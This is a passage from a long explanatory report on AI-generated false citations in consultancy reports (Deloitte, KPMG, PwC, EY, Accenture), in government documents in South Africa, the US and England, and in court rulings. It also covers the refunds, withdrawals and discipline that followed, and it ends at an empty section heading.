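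Deloitte repaid the instalment, about 22% of the fee, and kept roughly A$340,000. The size of the refund depended on how the contract divided the payments. Rishniw's letter contains no estimate of what the errors cost the government or how much of the work they spoiled.

Natalie James, who heads the employment department, told senators on October 9 that Deloitte had not apologized. She later clarified that it had apologized on August 22, but only for the inconvenience. On October 14, Deloitte's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, sent James a full apology on behalf of the firm. In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), Gorton accepted that the firm was to blame and that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

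In its letter of September 2, Deloitte wrote that staff had reviewed the AI's output in line with their training and the firm's policies, but that the review had missed some errors. That is hard to reconcile with what its chief executive, Gorton, conceded six weeks later, that the firm had not followed its own review processes. Gorton did not specify which steps staff had skipped or who should have carried them out.

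The partner responsible for the report was leaving the firm by early December. A source told the Australian Financial Review that the partner, whom the newspaper did not name, was "retiring", according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). James told senators she believed Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to check the AI's output, but she did not know how many.

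### The corrected versions

Deloitte delivered new versions of both documents on September 26. It told the employment department that the firm's chief risk officer had directed a "comprehensive independent review" of them. Deloitte had corrected citations, rewritten the summary of the *Amato* case and edited the text for clarity.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations put the new Final Report on its website on October 3, the Friday before a long weekend in much of Australia. *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the department's web page for the report, described "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Tadros and Karp found that more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes had been deleted and the reference list had been rewritten. The description also left out the *Amato* summary, which was in the main text.

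The new version disclosed for the first time that Deloitte had used AI. Deloitte's letter mentions only one addition on the subject, a note in the methodology about the agreed code analysis, which the firm did not blame for the errors. The letter lists no note about MyAssist or about using ChatGPT on the citations, so readers apparently weren't told about the use of AI that Deloitte did blame. That would explain why many of them connected the false references with the code analysis.

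The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the report again on February 3, 2026, "to address identified corrections", but did not explain on its website what these were. The corrections came after the review under Deloitte's chief risk officer.

### Do the findings stand?

Deloitte told the employment department in September that none of the changes affected its findings or recommendations. A department spokesman agreed that "the substance of the independent review is retained". Rudge argued that nobody could trust the recommendations any longer, because "the core analysis was done by an AI" and Deloitte had not disclosed this at first.

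Rudge is right that the original report hid the use of AI from the public. But the client had approved the analysis of computer code in advance, and Deloitte traced the false citations to a different task. An invented book in a footnote doesn't show that the code analysis was wrong, and the released correspondence identifies no error in it.

That is far from showing that the analysis was right. Only Deloitte's own account confines the damage to late editing, and the firm had an obvious interest in protecting the technical work. Its earlier accounts of the errors had also turned out to be incomplete or wrong. A source told Tadros and Karp that an internal Deloitte review blamed human error and reached no conclusion on whether staff had misused AI. Deloitte had already told the finance department in a letter that AI tools produced the false citations.

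The invented sources also weakened some parts of the report more than others. Deloitte found poor documentation, undetected defects in the system and a punitive approach that worsened the effects of those defects. These findings could rest on the code, interviews and documents supplied by the employment department, and the report cites many such records. The findings criticized the department, so it is less likely that the department defended them merely because they were convenient. The invented books and articles mostly concern law, regulation and administrative theory. Recommendations that draw on these subjects, like the one that cited Carney, lost some of their published support.

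Outsiders can't check the stronger parts of the report because Deloitte keeps the interview records on file and the footnotes identify them only by codes such as "MR18". Readers have to trust that each record exists and supports the text. The false references among the sources they could check gave them a reason to doubt these records too. In September, Rishniw similarly warned Deloitte that the errors could undermine "the substance and credibility" of the analysis.

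In the limitations section of its Statement of Assurance, published as *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), Deloitte described the work as advisory and not carried out under Australian auditing standards. It said it believed its statements were accurate but gave no warranty that they were complete.

A review that both sides trusted would have been useful. In October 2026 the employment department confirmed that some of the most severe penalties would resume the following week, more than two years after it began suspending them (Brookes, 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*). The department pointed to IT changes and better training. Welfare advocates replied that the government had not shown how it had dealt with unfair and unlawful decisions.

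### The finance department's review

The finance department first learned of the errors from the press. At a Senate hearing in October 2025, its officials called Deloitte's behavior "troubling" but did not call it unethical, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

On October 27 the finance department sent Deloitte a list of questions. It asked whether the people investigating the errors were independent of the project team, whether other clients had complained about AI, and how Deloitte knew that its other reports did not contain similar errors. The department also wrote to every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year to ask about the quality of the firm's work.

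When officials appeared before senators on December 3, the finance department was still reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers, as Rishniw confirmed in Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). The department was also investigating whether the firm had breached the government's code of conduct for suppliers. Employment department officials said they could seek more money back if Deloitte had breached the code.

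The finance department does not appear to have announced the result of the review. The department's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), a briefing on supplier conduct for Senate hearings in February 2026, discusses several troubled suppliers in its background notes, but not Deloitte. That proves little, since officials had written a separate briefing on the consulting firm PwC and may have done the same for Deloitte. *Integrity in Procurement* also states that three successive reports to the Senate recorded no breaches of the code. However, those reports cover only consultancy contracts worth A$2 million or more, and Deloitte's contract for the welfare review was far too small to be included.

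The finance department can suspend suppliers, and in August 2024 it suspended a company called McNair from the same supplier list over an employee's conduct. McNair commissioned a report from an outside firm, dismissed the employee and introduced new checks, and its managing director resigned. The department lifted the suspension on September 5, 2025, the day Rishniw met Deloitte to discuss the false citations. There is no public sign that it ever suspended Deloitte.

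## What happened with other consulting firms' reports?

While Australian officials were still questioning Deloitte, a reporter in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, found citations to nonexistent research papers in a second government report by the firm. GPTZero, an AI-detection company, has since reported bad citations in publications from EY, KPMG, PwC and Accenture. Governments had paid for both Deloitte reports. The other firms gave their reports away, often to attract business, so readers had no contract to enforce when the citations were wrong.

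### Deloitte's health workforce plan

In March 2023, Newfoundland and Labrador hired Deloitte to work out how to recruit and keep more health workers. The contract was worth C$1.1 million (Government of Newfoundland and Labrador, *Health Human Resources Plan to Improve System Underway as Contract Awarded*, 2023). The province eventually paid about C$1.6 million in eight instalments (Paoli, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, 2025).

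The government published the 526-page plan in May 2025. Six months later, the local news outlet The Independent reported in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* that at least four citations were to papers that did not exist or that it could not trace. The article did not give the total number of citations, so the share of false ones is unknown.

Deloitte argued that retention bonuses save money because replacing staff costs more, and cited a paper on the cost-effectiveness of a retention program for rural nurses. Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor named as a co-author, said her team had studied rural nursing but had never analyzed cost-effectiveness or had the financial data to do so. Deloitte also claimed that hiring locally is usually cheapest, citing a paper on the cost-effectiveness of local recruitment. Gail Tomblin Murphy, who was listed as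 an author, said that paper "does not exist" and that she had worked with only three of the six other people listed.

A third citation concerned the workload and stress of respiratory therapists during the pandemic. It linked to a real journal's website, but to an article about something else. Testing whether links open, as the client's staff did in Australia, would not have exposed this citation. The journal's owner later confirmed that it had never published the paper.

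These papers' titles closely match the claims they were supposed to support. Someone may have written the claims first and then asked a model for sources, though the match alone doesn't prove it. Chris Bruce, a resident who complained about the plan, called adding citations this way "a very backwards way to do research", according to The Independent's *Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report*. The false citation about therapists probably did little harm, because few people would dispute that the pandemic was stressful for them. The two papers on costs matter more, because they were cited to support advice on spending public money.

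Deloitte replied three days after the story appeared. In The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*, an unnamed spokesperson said the firm had not used AI to write the plan, only "to support a small number of research citations". Deloitte accepted full responsibility for the accuracy of its citations and promised to correct them, but stood by its recommendations. It did not answer questions about a refund.

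### Did the province get its money back?

The province does not appear to have received any money back. In March 2026 the health department said it was "reviewing options related to compensation", according to CFJC Today's *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026). The department has not since announced a refund or a formal demand for one. The 2023 contract had no terms on AI, but that alone does not necessarily rule out a claim. Australia's employment department, for example, recovered the last instalment it paid Deloitte partly on the ground that the firm's work fell short of professional standards.

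The province may have weakened its own case by defending the plan. In August 2026 the health department said the plan's long-term value lay in its model for forecasting staff needs, which the false citations had not affected. The model may be unaffected, but the invented papers on costs supported advice about recruitment and bonuses.

The government also consulted Deloitte on what to tell the press. *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026) describes internal emails about the government's first response. According to Ricochet, a news site that worked on the story with The Independent, an official circulated a draft statement with a note that the health minister, her deputy and "Deloitte" had approved it. Deloitte then asked for a small edit. The minister was uncomfortable with the draft and wrote her own statement instead. The health department says it consulted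 Deloitte only to confirm the timing of the firm's review, but outsiders can't verify this because the government blacked out the requested edit. In Australia, by contrast, an official had refused to comment on a statement that Deloitte drafted.

Bruce had complained to the province's accounting regulator. The regulator opened an investigation but dropped it in May 2026 without ruling on the false citations. The province had hired Deloitte Inc., a consulting company, but the regulator oversees Deloitte LLP, the accounting firm. No accountant under the regulator's authority had worked on the plan. Ryan Stack, an accounting professor at Acadia University, told reporters that Deloitte's consultants benefit from the reputation of its auditors without facing the same scrutiny. A court can refer a lawyer who cites invented cases to the bar, but the complaint against Deloitte's consultants reached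 no body that could discipline them.

The province added terms on AI to its procurement contract templates on December 2, 2025, ten days after the first story, and introduced new bid forms in January, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*. Bidders must now declare every intended or potential use of AI. The province can assess the risks before or after it awards a contract, order a supplier to turn off AI functions, and audit how the supplier uses AI.

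These rules would have given officials a reason to check Deloitte's citations more closely. But a declaration made when a firm bids may not cover how its staff use a chatbot two years later. Deloitte's Australian client had approved one use of AI, and the firm traced the errors to a different one. The bid form also covers only the use of AI, so a firm doesn't have to state on it whether anyone has opened the sources.

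Deloitte kept its other work for the province. In June 2025, before the errors came to light, the government had chosen the firm to review nursing staff. *Core Staffing Review Finds Health Care System Needs Better Support, More Efficiency* (Strickland, 2026) describes the resulting report, which came out in October 2026.

### KPMG's report on AI agents

KPMG's October 2025 report, *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, summarized the firm's annual study of how companies treat their customers. Agentic AI systems carry out tasks as well as answer questions. All 45 citations were in a part of the report about companies in many countries that were supposedly using such systems.

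GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* checked every citation. Five were accurate, 12 were too vague to trace, and 28 seemed to refer to a real source but gave a wrong title, author or date. Most were therefore misattributed rather than fabricated.

Some of these errors were minor. GPTZero counted 40 of the 45 titles as fake, including "Phase 1 of Woven City Development: Press Release". Toyota had issued a press release about finishing that phase, under a longer title, and a reader could have found it quickly.

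The investigators also checked whether the 33 sources they could identify supported what KPMG had written, though they did not check every claim. They judged that 12 did, 7 partly did and 14 did not. Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported the text, compared with six of the 16 that GPTZero classed as outright hallucinations. These numbers are small, but they show that correcting the titles would have left many of the worst errors in place.

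KPMG described East Japan Railway as using AI agents to recommend trips and predict disruptions, but the source was a 2019 press release that did not mention AI. The "agents" in KPMG's source on the Dutch telecoms company KPN were human employees. KPMG also wrote that the airline Emirates had a chatbot called Sara that could change passengers' flights. Sara is a robot assistant, and it can't change bookings.

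GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI research tool for examples of companies using AI agents, and that the tool supplied them whether or not they existed. This is an inference from the pattern of errors, particularly the paraphrased titles, which a person copying references would be unlikely to produce so consistently. The Financial Times confirmed the errors, and UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what KPMG had written about them, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*.

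KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026. By then, trade publications and a major Czech newspaper had covered it, and GPTZero found ChatGPT and Gemini citing it in their answers. One widely repeated figure was that 55% of chief executives ranked AI as their top investment priority. GPTZero found this suspicious because another KPMG report from the same month put the figure at 71%. But the 71% were executives who called AI "a top investment priority", a looser test, so both figures could be right.

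### PwC's reports in the Middle East

For the PwC instalment of *Chasing the Hallucinations*, GPTZero examined four reports that PwC Middle East had published between 2024 and 2026. Newspapers covered the findings in late July 2026, including The Irish Times in *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026). According to International Accounting Bulletin, the reports were meant to help PwC's partners win consulting work.

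Only four citations across the four reports met GPTZero's definition of a fake. One was to an article about electric cars and air quality in Riyadh that the investigators could not find. Two were among the 17 references in *Transforming Governance*, a 2025 report promoting Citizen Pulse, a PwC method for collecting and analyzing citizens' views.

The bigger problem with *Transforming Governance* was PwC's claim that public bodies in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia were using its own product, Citizen Pulse. For Denmark and Australia, it cited the home pages of government service portals, which don't mention Citizen Pulse. For the United States, it cited a press release from the software company Qualtrics that mentions neither Citizen Pulse nor the two agencies supposedly using it.

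GPTZero concluded that PwC appeared to have hallucinated both the product and its government customers, but the evidence doesn't quite support that. PwC's Australian firm seems to have run surveys under the name Citizen Pulse between 2018 and 2023, and a government can use a consultant's method without announcing it online. Still, PwC cited sources that did not support its claims.

Other errors were easier to confirm. A report on electric vehicles put the number of public charging points in China at 13 million and cited the International Energy Agency, whose figure was 3.58 million. It also cited a German bus association's statement as the source for a chart of "global megatrends", but the statement, written entirely in German, had nothing to do with the chart.

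One web address in the reports included a tag that ChatGPT adds to links. Someone probably found the page through ChatGPT, but the tag doesn't show that ChatGPT wrote the report. GPTZero's detector gave *Transforming Governance* an 84% chance of being entirely AI-generated, which is weaker evidence than a source that contradicts the text. The reports also contained mistakes that look human, such as a missing letter and a skipped reference number.

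PwC told the Financial Times that it had quality control processes and expected all its people to follow them, according to TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations*. The Decoder reports that PwC also said it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations". New citations might support the figure for charging points, but they can't support the claims about Citizen Pulse unless evidence for those claims exists.

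### EY and Accenture

EY had already withdrawn a report after an earlier GPTZero investigation. The accounting news site Going Concern said the report came from EY's Canadian firm and was full of made-up sources.

Accenture's case, from November 2026, is less clear. GPTZero flagged 15 of 89 citations in a 2025 paper on farming policy by Accenture's African arm and IE University. It flagged another 16 in two unofficial research papers that Accenture employees had posted online. *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (Tech Times UK, 2026) combines these in its headline but warns against calling them 31 nonexistent studies, because GPTZero also flags real works with wrong details.

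Accenture said that its review of the farming paper had found "human error" and "no evidence" of AI hallucinations. It did not explain how it reached this conclusion. Human error is possible, since people miscopy references and citation software makes mistakes, but it would not excuse the errors. The paper credited predictive AI with detecting a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador with 99.1% accuracy, while the study it cited was about Africa, according to GPTZero. Accenture promised to correct and republish the paper, and IE University said its authors were reviewing the sources and data.

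GPTZero chooses which findings to publish, so the absence of a firm such as McKinsey from this list doesn't show that its reports are sound.

### What clients and readers can do

A client that has paid for a report can demand corrections, withhold an unpaid instalment or ask for a refund. Newfoundland's experience suggests that clients don't always use these options. A client may want to keep a flawed report because it has already based decisions on it and would otherwise have to explain the purchase to taxpayers.

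When a report is free, the firm that published it decides whether to correct or withdraw it. KPMG and EY withdrew their free reports entirely, whereas Deloitte's two paid reports stayed in use with corrections. One likely reason is that a free report is useful to a firm mostly as advertising, and it no longer works as advertising once newspapers write about its errors. But withdrawing a report costs the firm little money and doesn't reach the people who have already quoted it.

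Readers who relied on one of these reports can start by finding the original source for each claim they reused, since a news article or a chatbot's answer may only repeat the consultant's mistake. If the claim is about a company or agency, asking that organization may be quicker, as the denials from UBS and the others show. They should also save a copy of the report, because the firm may change or remove it, and correct their own documents if a claim is wrong or unsupported.

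Readers can also ask the firm for its evidence, although it has no contractual duty to answer. They can report the errors to the AI Incident Database, a public register that lists the KPMG report as Incident 1563. An entry there lets other readers know about the errors but doesn't oblige the firm to correct them. A company that hired one of these firms because of a free report does have a contract, but it covers the new work, not the report.

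| Report | Who paid | Problems with citations | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, health workforce plan (2025) | Newfoundland and Labrador, about C$1.6 million | At least 4 false; total not given | Deloitte corrected citations; province announced no refund but changed its bidding rules |
| KPMG, *Total Experience* (2025) | Free to readers | 28 of 45 with wrong details, 12 untraceable | KPMG withdrew the report |
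| PwC Middle East, four reports (2024–2026) | Free to readers | 4 fake, including 2 of 17 in *Transforming Governance* | PwC said it was updating some citations |
| EY Canada | Free to readers | Made-up sources | EY withdrew the report |
| Accenture and IE University, farming policy paper (2025) | Free to readers | 15 of 89 flagged | Accenture blamed human error and promised a corrected version |

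## What happened when governments and judges published invented sources themselves?

A client who pays for a faulty report can at least ask for a refund. People affected by a government policy or a court order have no contract to rely on, and the document may already bind them. A minister can withdraw a draft policy with a short announcement, but someone often has to go to court to undo a decision by an agency or a judge.

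### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published a draft national policy on AI on April 10, 2026, and gave the public two months to comment. The draft proposed an AI commission, an ethics board and a regulator, along with tax breaks and grants for companies, according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). The news site News24 then found that several academic journals cited in the draft were "completely fictitious", ITWeb reported.

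The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced on April 26 that he was withdrawing the draft because an internal check had confirmed that its reference list contained invented sources. He said this was "not a mere technical issue" and called unverified AI citations "the most plausible explanation". That was a well-informed inference, but his statement did not say that anyone in the department had admitted using AI.

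ITWeb reports up to six false references in the draft. The law firm DLA Piper says in *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that they made up at least 10% of the academic references. If both figures are right, the draft cited no more than about 60 academic sources, and one official could probably have looked them all up in a day or two.

At least three offices let the draft AI policy through. The department wrote it and was supposed to check its quality, Malatsi was the minister in charge, and Cabinet approved it for public comment at a meeting on March 25. *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (SAnews, 2026) lists that meeting together with a special sitting on April 1. In a statement carried by the news service allAfrica, Malatsi promised "consequence management" for the people responsible for drafting the policy and checking its quality.

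Malatsi later gave a fuller account of how this happened. *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026), whose title quotes the minister, called it the clearest yet. Ministers understandably read a draft policy for its proposals and not its references, so Cabinet's approval gave no protection against false sources, and catching them depended on checks inside the department. The drafters had made human oversight of AI one of the policy's principles, as DLA Piper points out, but had not applied it to their own work.

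The legal withdrawal took much longer than the announcement. The government said on June 5 that Cabinet had approved the withdrawal, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). Malatsi's formal notice appeared in the Government Gazette, the state's official journal, on June 12 and took effect that day. Comments were due by June 10, so the draft formally stayed open for the whole comment period, although the minister had disowned it in the third week.

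By then the department had placed two officials on precautionary suspension, which keeps employees away from work during an investigation and is not a finding of guilt. The internal inquiry was still under way in mid-June, and the department does not appear to have published the outcome. Malatsi was still minister in September.

The department had planned to publish a new draft for comment in January 2027. According to Schutters (2026) in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, Malatsi promised in September to publish one by March. A handful of invented references will therefore have delayed South Africa by close to a year. DLA Piper saw some benefit in the delay, because the original draft had other weaknesses. For instance, the draft proposed an insurance fund for people harmed by AI when nobody was clearly liable, but didn't say who would pay for it.

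### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

American officials played down a similar discovery. In February 2025, President Trump gave a commission chaired by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., 100 days to assess the causes of chronic illness in children. The White House published the commission's "Make America Healthy Again" report on May 22. A week later, NOTUS reported that seven of the report's sources did not appear to exist. The report listed the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as first author on a study of anxiety in adolescents, but she told NOTUS she had not written it.

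The first version had 522 footnotes, and at least 21 of their links were dead, according to HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026), which cites the Washington Post. The Post also found web addresses with a ChatGPT marker, like the one in PwC's reports, so somebody had probably used ChatGPT to collect sources.

The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues". The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which Kennedy runs, said it had corrected minor citation and formatting errors and that the report's substance was unchanged. A corrected version went online the same day.

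Officials were wrong to describe citations to nonexistent studies as formatting errors. Deloitte eventually admitted that AI had caused its errors, but the White House and HHS never gave a comparable explanation, and no official is known to have been disciplined.

The report made recommendations but changed no rules, so there was little to challenge in court. HHS continued to have trouble with its sources. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026), a strongly worded technology blog article, describes a document that Kennedy sent to Congress the following month to defend new COVID vaccine recommendations. Some of the studies the document cited were unpublished, and others did not say what HHS claimed.

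### The teen pregnancy grants

A year later, HHS cited invented studies in documents that did have legal consequences. Congress created the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program in 2010 and gave it $101 million for 2026. By law, the program's Tier 1 funds may only be spent on repeating programs "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". Tier 2 funds pay for developing and testing new ones.

In June 2026, HHS canceled nearly all the existing grants and issued two notices inviting applications under new rules. Programs in both tiers now had to teach abstinence and "body literacy", which HHS described as a clear understanding of how a healthy body works. Two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and a sex education group sued in July.

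The notices cited seven articles. Kate Talmor, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, looked up each of them and described the results in a sworn declaration. Public Citizen (2026), a campaign group acting for the plaintiffs, summarized them in a brief to the court:

| Articles cited | What Talmor found |
|---|---|
| Two | No such article |
| Three | Real author, but no such article in the journal cited; the author had published something with a similar title elsewhere |
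| Two | Not challenged |

The brief argued that the real articles behind the three misattributed citations would not have helped HHS either. HHS had cited one on how adolescents make decisions about sex, but the article dealt with infection rates among adults with several partners. HHS had cited another for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent, but that article reviewed family planning methods based on tracking fertility.

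In a 61-page opinion on August 19, Judge Christopher Cooper of the federal district court in Washington wrote that the notices "(remarkably)" cited studies that "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions" attributed to them. He called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) quotes the passage from page 46.

Nobody has proved that HHS used AI to write the notices. Cooper recognized a familiar pattern, and the plaintiffs said only that AI use was "reasonable to infer". HHS did not answer the Washington Post's questions. The evidence that the citations were false is much stronger. News reports credit the count to Cooper, but according to Crosscheck he was quoting Talmor, who represents one side. Still, anyone can repeat her searches, and Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705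 Stay* (2026) states that HHS did not defend the sources.

### Why invented evidence matters in court

The Administrative Procedure Act lets American judges set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious". An agency has to consider what Congress told it to consider, and its explanation has to fit the evidence. In a 1983 case about car safety, the Supreme Court required a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made", and a study that nobody carried out can't supply those facts. Judges don't decide whether the policy is wise. Cooper wrote that HHS was "perfectly entitled to formulate its own views" on teen pregnancy, and even on whether it was worth preventing.

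The law on these grants made the problem worse because it required proof that Tier 1 programs worked. HHS itself had written of a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide". Cooper reasoned that, under the earlier rules, HHS would have struggled to fund such a program in Tier 1, let alone require one. Crosscheck argues that the invented studies appeared exactly where HHS needed research that did not exist. When Topaz and colleagues tested models in that situation, the models often invented references, but nobody outside HHS knows how its staff found the seven articles.

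HHS also can't repair the decision by replacing the references, as Deloitte did with its reports. Under the Supreme Court's *Chenery* decisions of the 1940s, a court judges an agency's action on the reasons the agency gave when it acted. If HHS found excellent studies of body literacy now, it would generally have to make a new decision based on them. It could still point to evidence it considered at the time, and it told Cooper that a full review of the record would show its actions were reasonable.

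A policy backed by plenty of good evidence might still survive a single false footnote, because the same law tells judges to consider whether an error did any harm. Cooper would probably have blocked this policy even if all seven articles had been real, since he had several other reasons for doubting the new rules. He found important criteria unexplained, and noted that HHS had not rebutted evidence that teaching only abstinence is generally ineffective, according to Common Dreams. The plaintiffs devoted one paragraph of a long brief to the citations.

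### What the ruling changed

In *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Judge Cooper (2026) barred HHS from carrying out the new policy until he makes a final ruling, but he did not give the plaintiffs their grants back. He found only that the policy was "likely" unlawful, so HHS could still win the case.

Common Dreams reported that the canceled grants were worth about $67 million. K-12 Dive reported that Cooper did not order HHS to restore them because he doubted that his court had jurisdiction. Another federal law sends many claims over government contracts to a special court, and the two sides disagreed about whether these grants were contracts.

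A month later, the grant recipients were little better off. With less than a week of the fiscal year left, HHS had spent about $500,000 of the $101 million, according to a letter from members of Congress reported in NPR's *Congress passed $100 million for teen pregnancy prevention* (2026). A Montana nonprofit that had taught sex education in 21 counties expected to lay off staff. In October, Hennepin County in Minnesota, one of the plaintiffs, accused the administration of illegally awarding program funds to a contractor with ties to Trump, according to Fitzgerald's *Minn. county alleges federal administration illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention funds* (2026). The county's lawyers said officials had made the award out of public view and in unusual haste.

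### A school plan and a football match

In August 2025, Newfoundland and Labrador released its Education Accord, a ten-year plan for schools and universities. Two education professors at Memorial University led the work. In September, before anyone had questioned Deloitte's health workforce plan for the province, CBC News reported that at least 15 of the Accord's sources did not exist.

One of the invented sources was a 2008 film called *Schoolyard Games*, supposedly made by Canada's National Film Board. The same reference appears in a University of Victoria style guide as a made-up example of how to cite a film. Either a language model or a person could have copied it from there, so it doesn't prove that anyone used AI. The plan recommended teaching students to use AI responsibly. The education department acknowledged a "small number of potential errors" and said a corrected version would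 go online, but it announced no discipline.

In England, an invented football match helped end a police chief's career. A safety committee in Birmingham decided in October 2025 to bar supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a game at Aston Villa. It acted on advice from West Midlands Police, whose evidence about the fans included a match against West Ham, a team Maccabi had never played. The match was a hallucinated event, not a fabricated citation, but it served the same purpose because the police presented it as evidence.

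Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told a committee of MPs that his force did not use AI. In January 2026 he wrote to correct this, saying the match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The chief inspector of police forces found that the force had overstated the danger from Maccabi fans and had looked for evidence to support the ban. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, then said she had lost confidence in Guildford, and he retired two days later, on January 16.

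Guildford might have kept his post if the invented match had been the only problem. But he had also given Parliament a false explanation, and the inspector criticised much more than one line of the evidence. A correction could not help the supporters, because the game had gone ahead without them in November.

### Invented cases in judges' orders

Some judges have signed orders containing false citations by lawyers, which judges are supposed to catch. In many American state courts, the winning side's lawyer drafts the order and the judge signs it, sometimes with few changes. This saves time, but that lawyer's unchecked research can become the court's ruling.

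In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, a trial court issued an order that relied on two cases that do not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted it. The order denied the wife's request to reopen the divorce, in which she argued that her husband had not properly notified her of it. When she appealed and pointed out the fake cases, the lawyer filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were also bogus, according to the appeals court. In June 2025, the appeals court fined the lawyer, threw out the order and sent the case back for a new decision. It suspected AI, but the lawyer had not admitted using it. The trial judge does not appear to have faced any public discipline.

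The wife got a new hearing only because she appealed and someone on her side looked up the cases. A litigant without the money or knowledge to appeal and check the cases might have accepted the order, since it came from a judge.

Two federal judges had to withdraw rulings the following month, and in both cases the errors came from their own staff. Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. A defense lawyer wrote to him that his opinion contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of other cases. Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public education. His order named people who had nothing to do with the case and quoted words that were not in the law. Wingate replaced the order, but at first he called the mistakes clerical and declined to explain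 further.

Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the committee that oversees the courts, asked both judges for an explanation in October 2025. Neals replied that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against his rules, and that the opinion had gone out before the usual review. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order, and that it too had gone out before its final checks. AI use is certain in these two cases, but not in the Georgia case. Neals said he had since put his ban on AI in writing. Wingate said he had added a second review of every draft, with printed copies of the cases it cites.

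The letters explain where the false text came from better than they explain how the drafts were approved. A ruling takes effect under the judge's name, so somebody had to issue each of these drafts as final. If an unchecked draft can be issued that way, a ban on AI addresses only part of the problem. Wingate's second review would address more of it, if somebody reads the printed cases.

Officials who decide disputes outside the ordinary courts have made similar mistakes. In August 2026, a commissioner at South Africa's state body for labor disputes ruled that six former Post Office employees could pursue unfair dismissal claims. The Post Office was in business rescue, a procedure that protects a struggling company from most legal claims. Broughton (2026) reported for the news agency GroundUp that a labor court found the commissioner had relied on a judgment that did not exist and had probably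 got it from AI. The court declared the ruling void because business rescue barred the claims. The invented judgment had supported the wrong answer to the main legal question, and the employees had prepared for a hearing they were not entitled to.

A month earlier, the same kind of error may have disadvantaged three municipal workers in a disciplinary hearing. The chairperson may have relied on invented authorities in two rulings, according to Moyo (2026) in *AI hallucinations strike again at SA courts*. A labor court judge halted the hearing until a court decides a separate application against those rulings.

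### Who faced consequences

| Document | Evidence of AI use | What happened to the document | What happened to the people responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft AI policy | Minister's "most plausible explanation" | Minister withdrew it | Department suspended two officials during its inquiry; minister stayed |
| "Make America Healthy Again" report | ChatGPT markers in web addresses | White House corrected it | No known discipline |
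| HHS grant notices | Judge's inference from the errors | Judge blocked the policy for now | No known discipline |
| Newfoundland Education Accord | Suspected from the errors | Department promised corrections | No known discipline |
| West Midlands Police advice | Chief constable admitted it | Match went ahead under the ban | Chief constable retired under pressure |
| *Shahid v. Esaam* order | Appeals court's suspicion | Appeals court threw it out | Court fined the lawyer; no known discipline of the judge |
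| Neals and Wingate rulings | Both judges admitted it | Judges withdrew them | No known public discipline of either judge |

Guildford is the only official here known to have lost a post, and he had the most obvious superior willing to act. Mahmood could not dismiss him herself, but her public statement left him in a very weak position. Kennedy answered to a president who supported his agenda, and the White House defended the report. The two suspended South Africans could still lose their jobs, although Malatsi's account suggests the people above them had not looked at the references either.

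Malatsi withdrew his draft within weeks of publishing it, before it bound anyone. HHS had known about the false citations since at least the plaintiffs' July 15 brief, but its lawyers kept defending the policy until Cooper blocked it. Admitting an error during a lawsuit may help the other side win, so an agency being sued has a reason to say as little as possible.

Federal judges face less risk of punishment than any of these officials. They keep their posts for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them, and other judges handle complaints about their conduct. A judge can fine a lawyer who cites invented cases in that judge's court, but Senator Grassley could only write to Judges Neals and Wingate and publish their replies.

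## Who has to check the sources in a court filing?

Courts have the clearest rules on who must check sources, because somebody has to sign every filing. In the United States, the person who signs a brief is responsible for the cases it cites, no matter who found them or what tool they used. Judges broadly agree on that, but less on who else should be responsible, such as the colleague who did the research, the firm that employs them both, or a second lawyer who let his name go on a brief he had not read.

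### What a signature certifies

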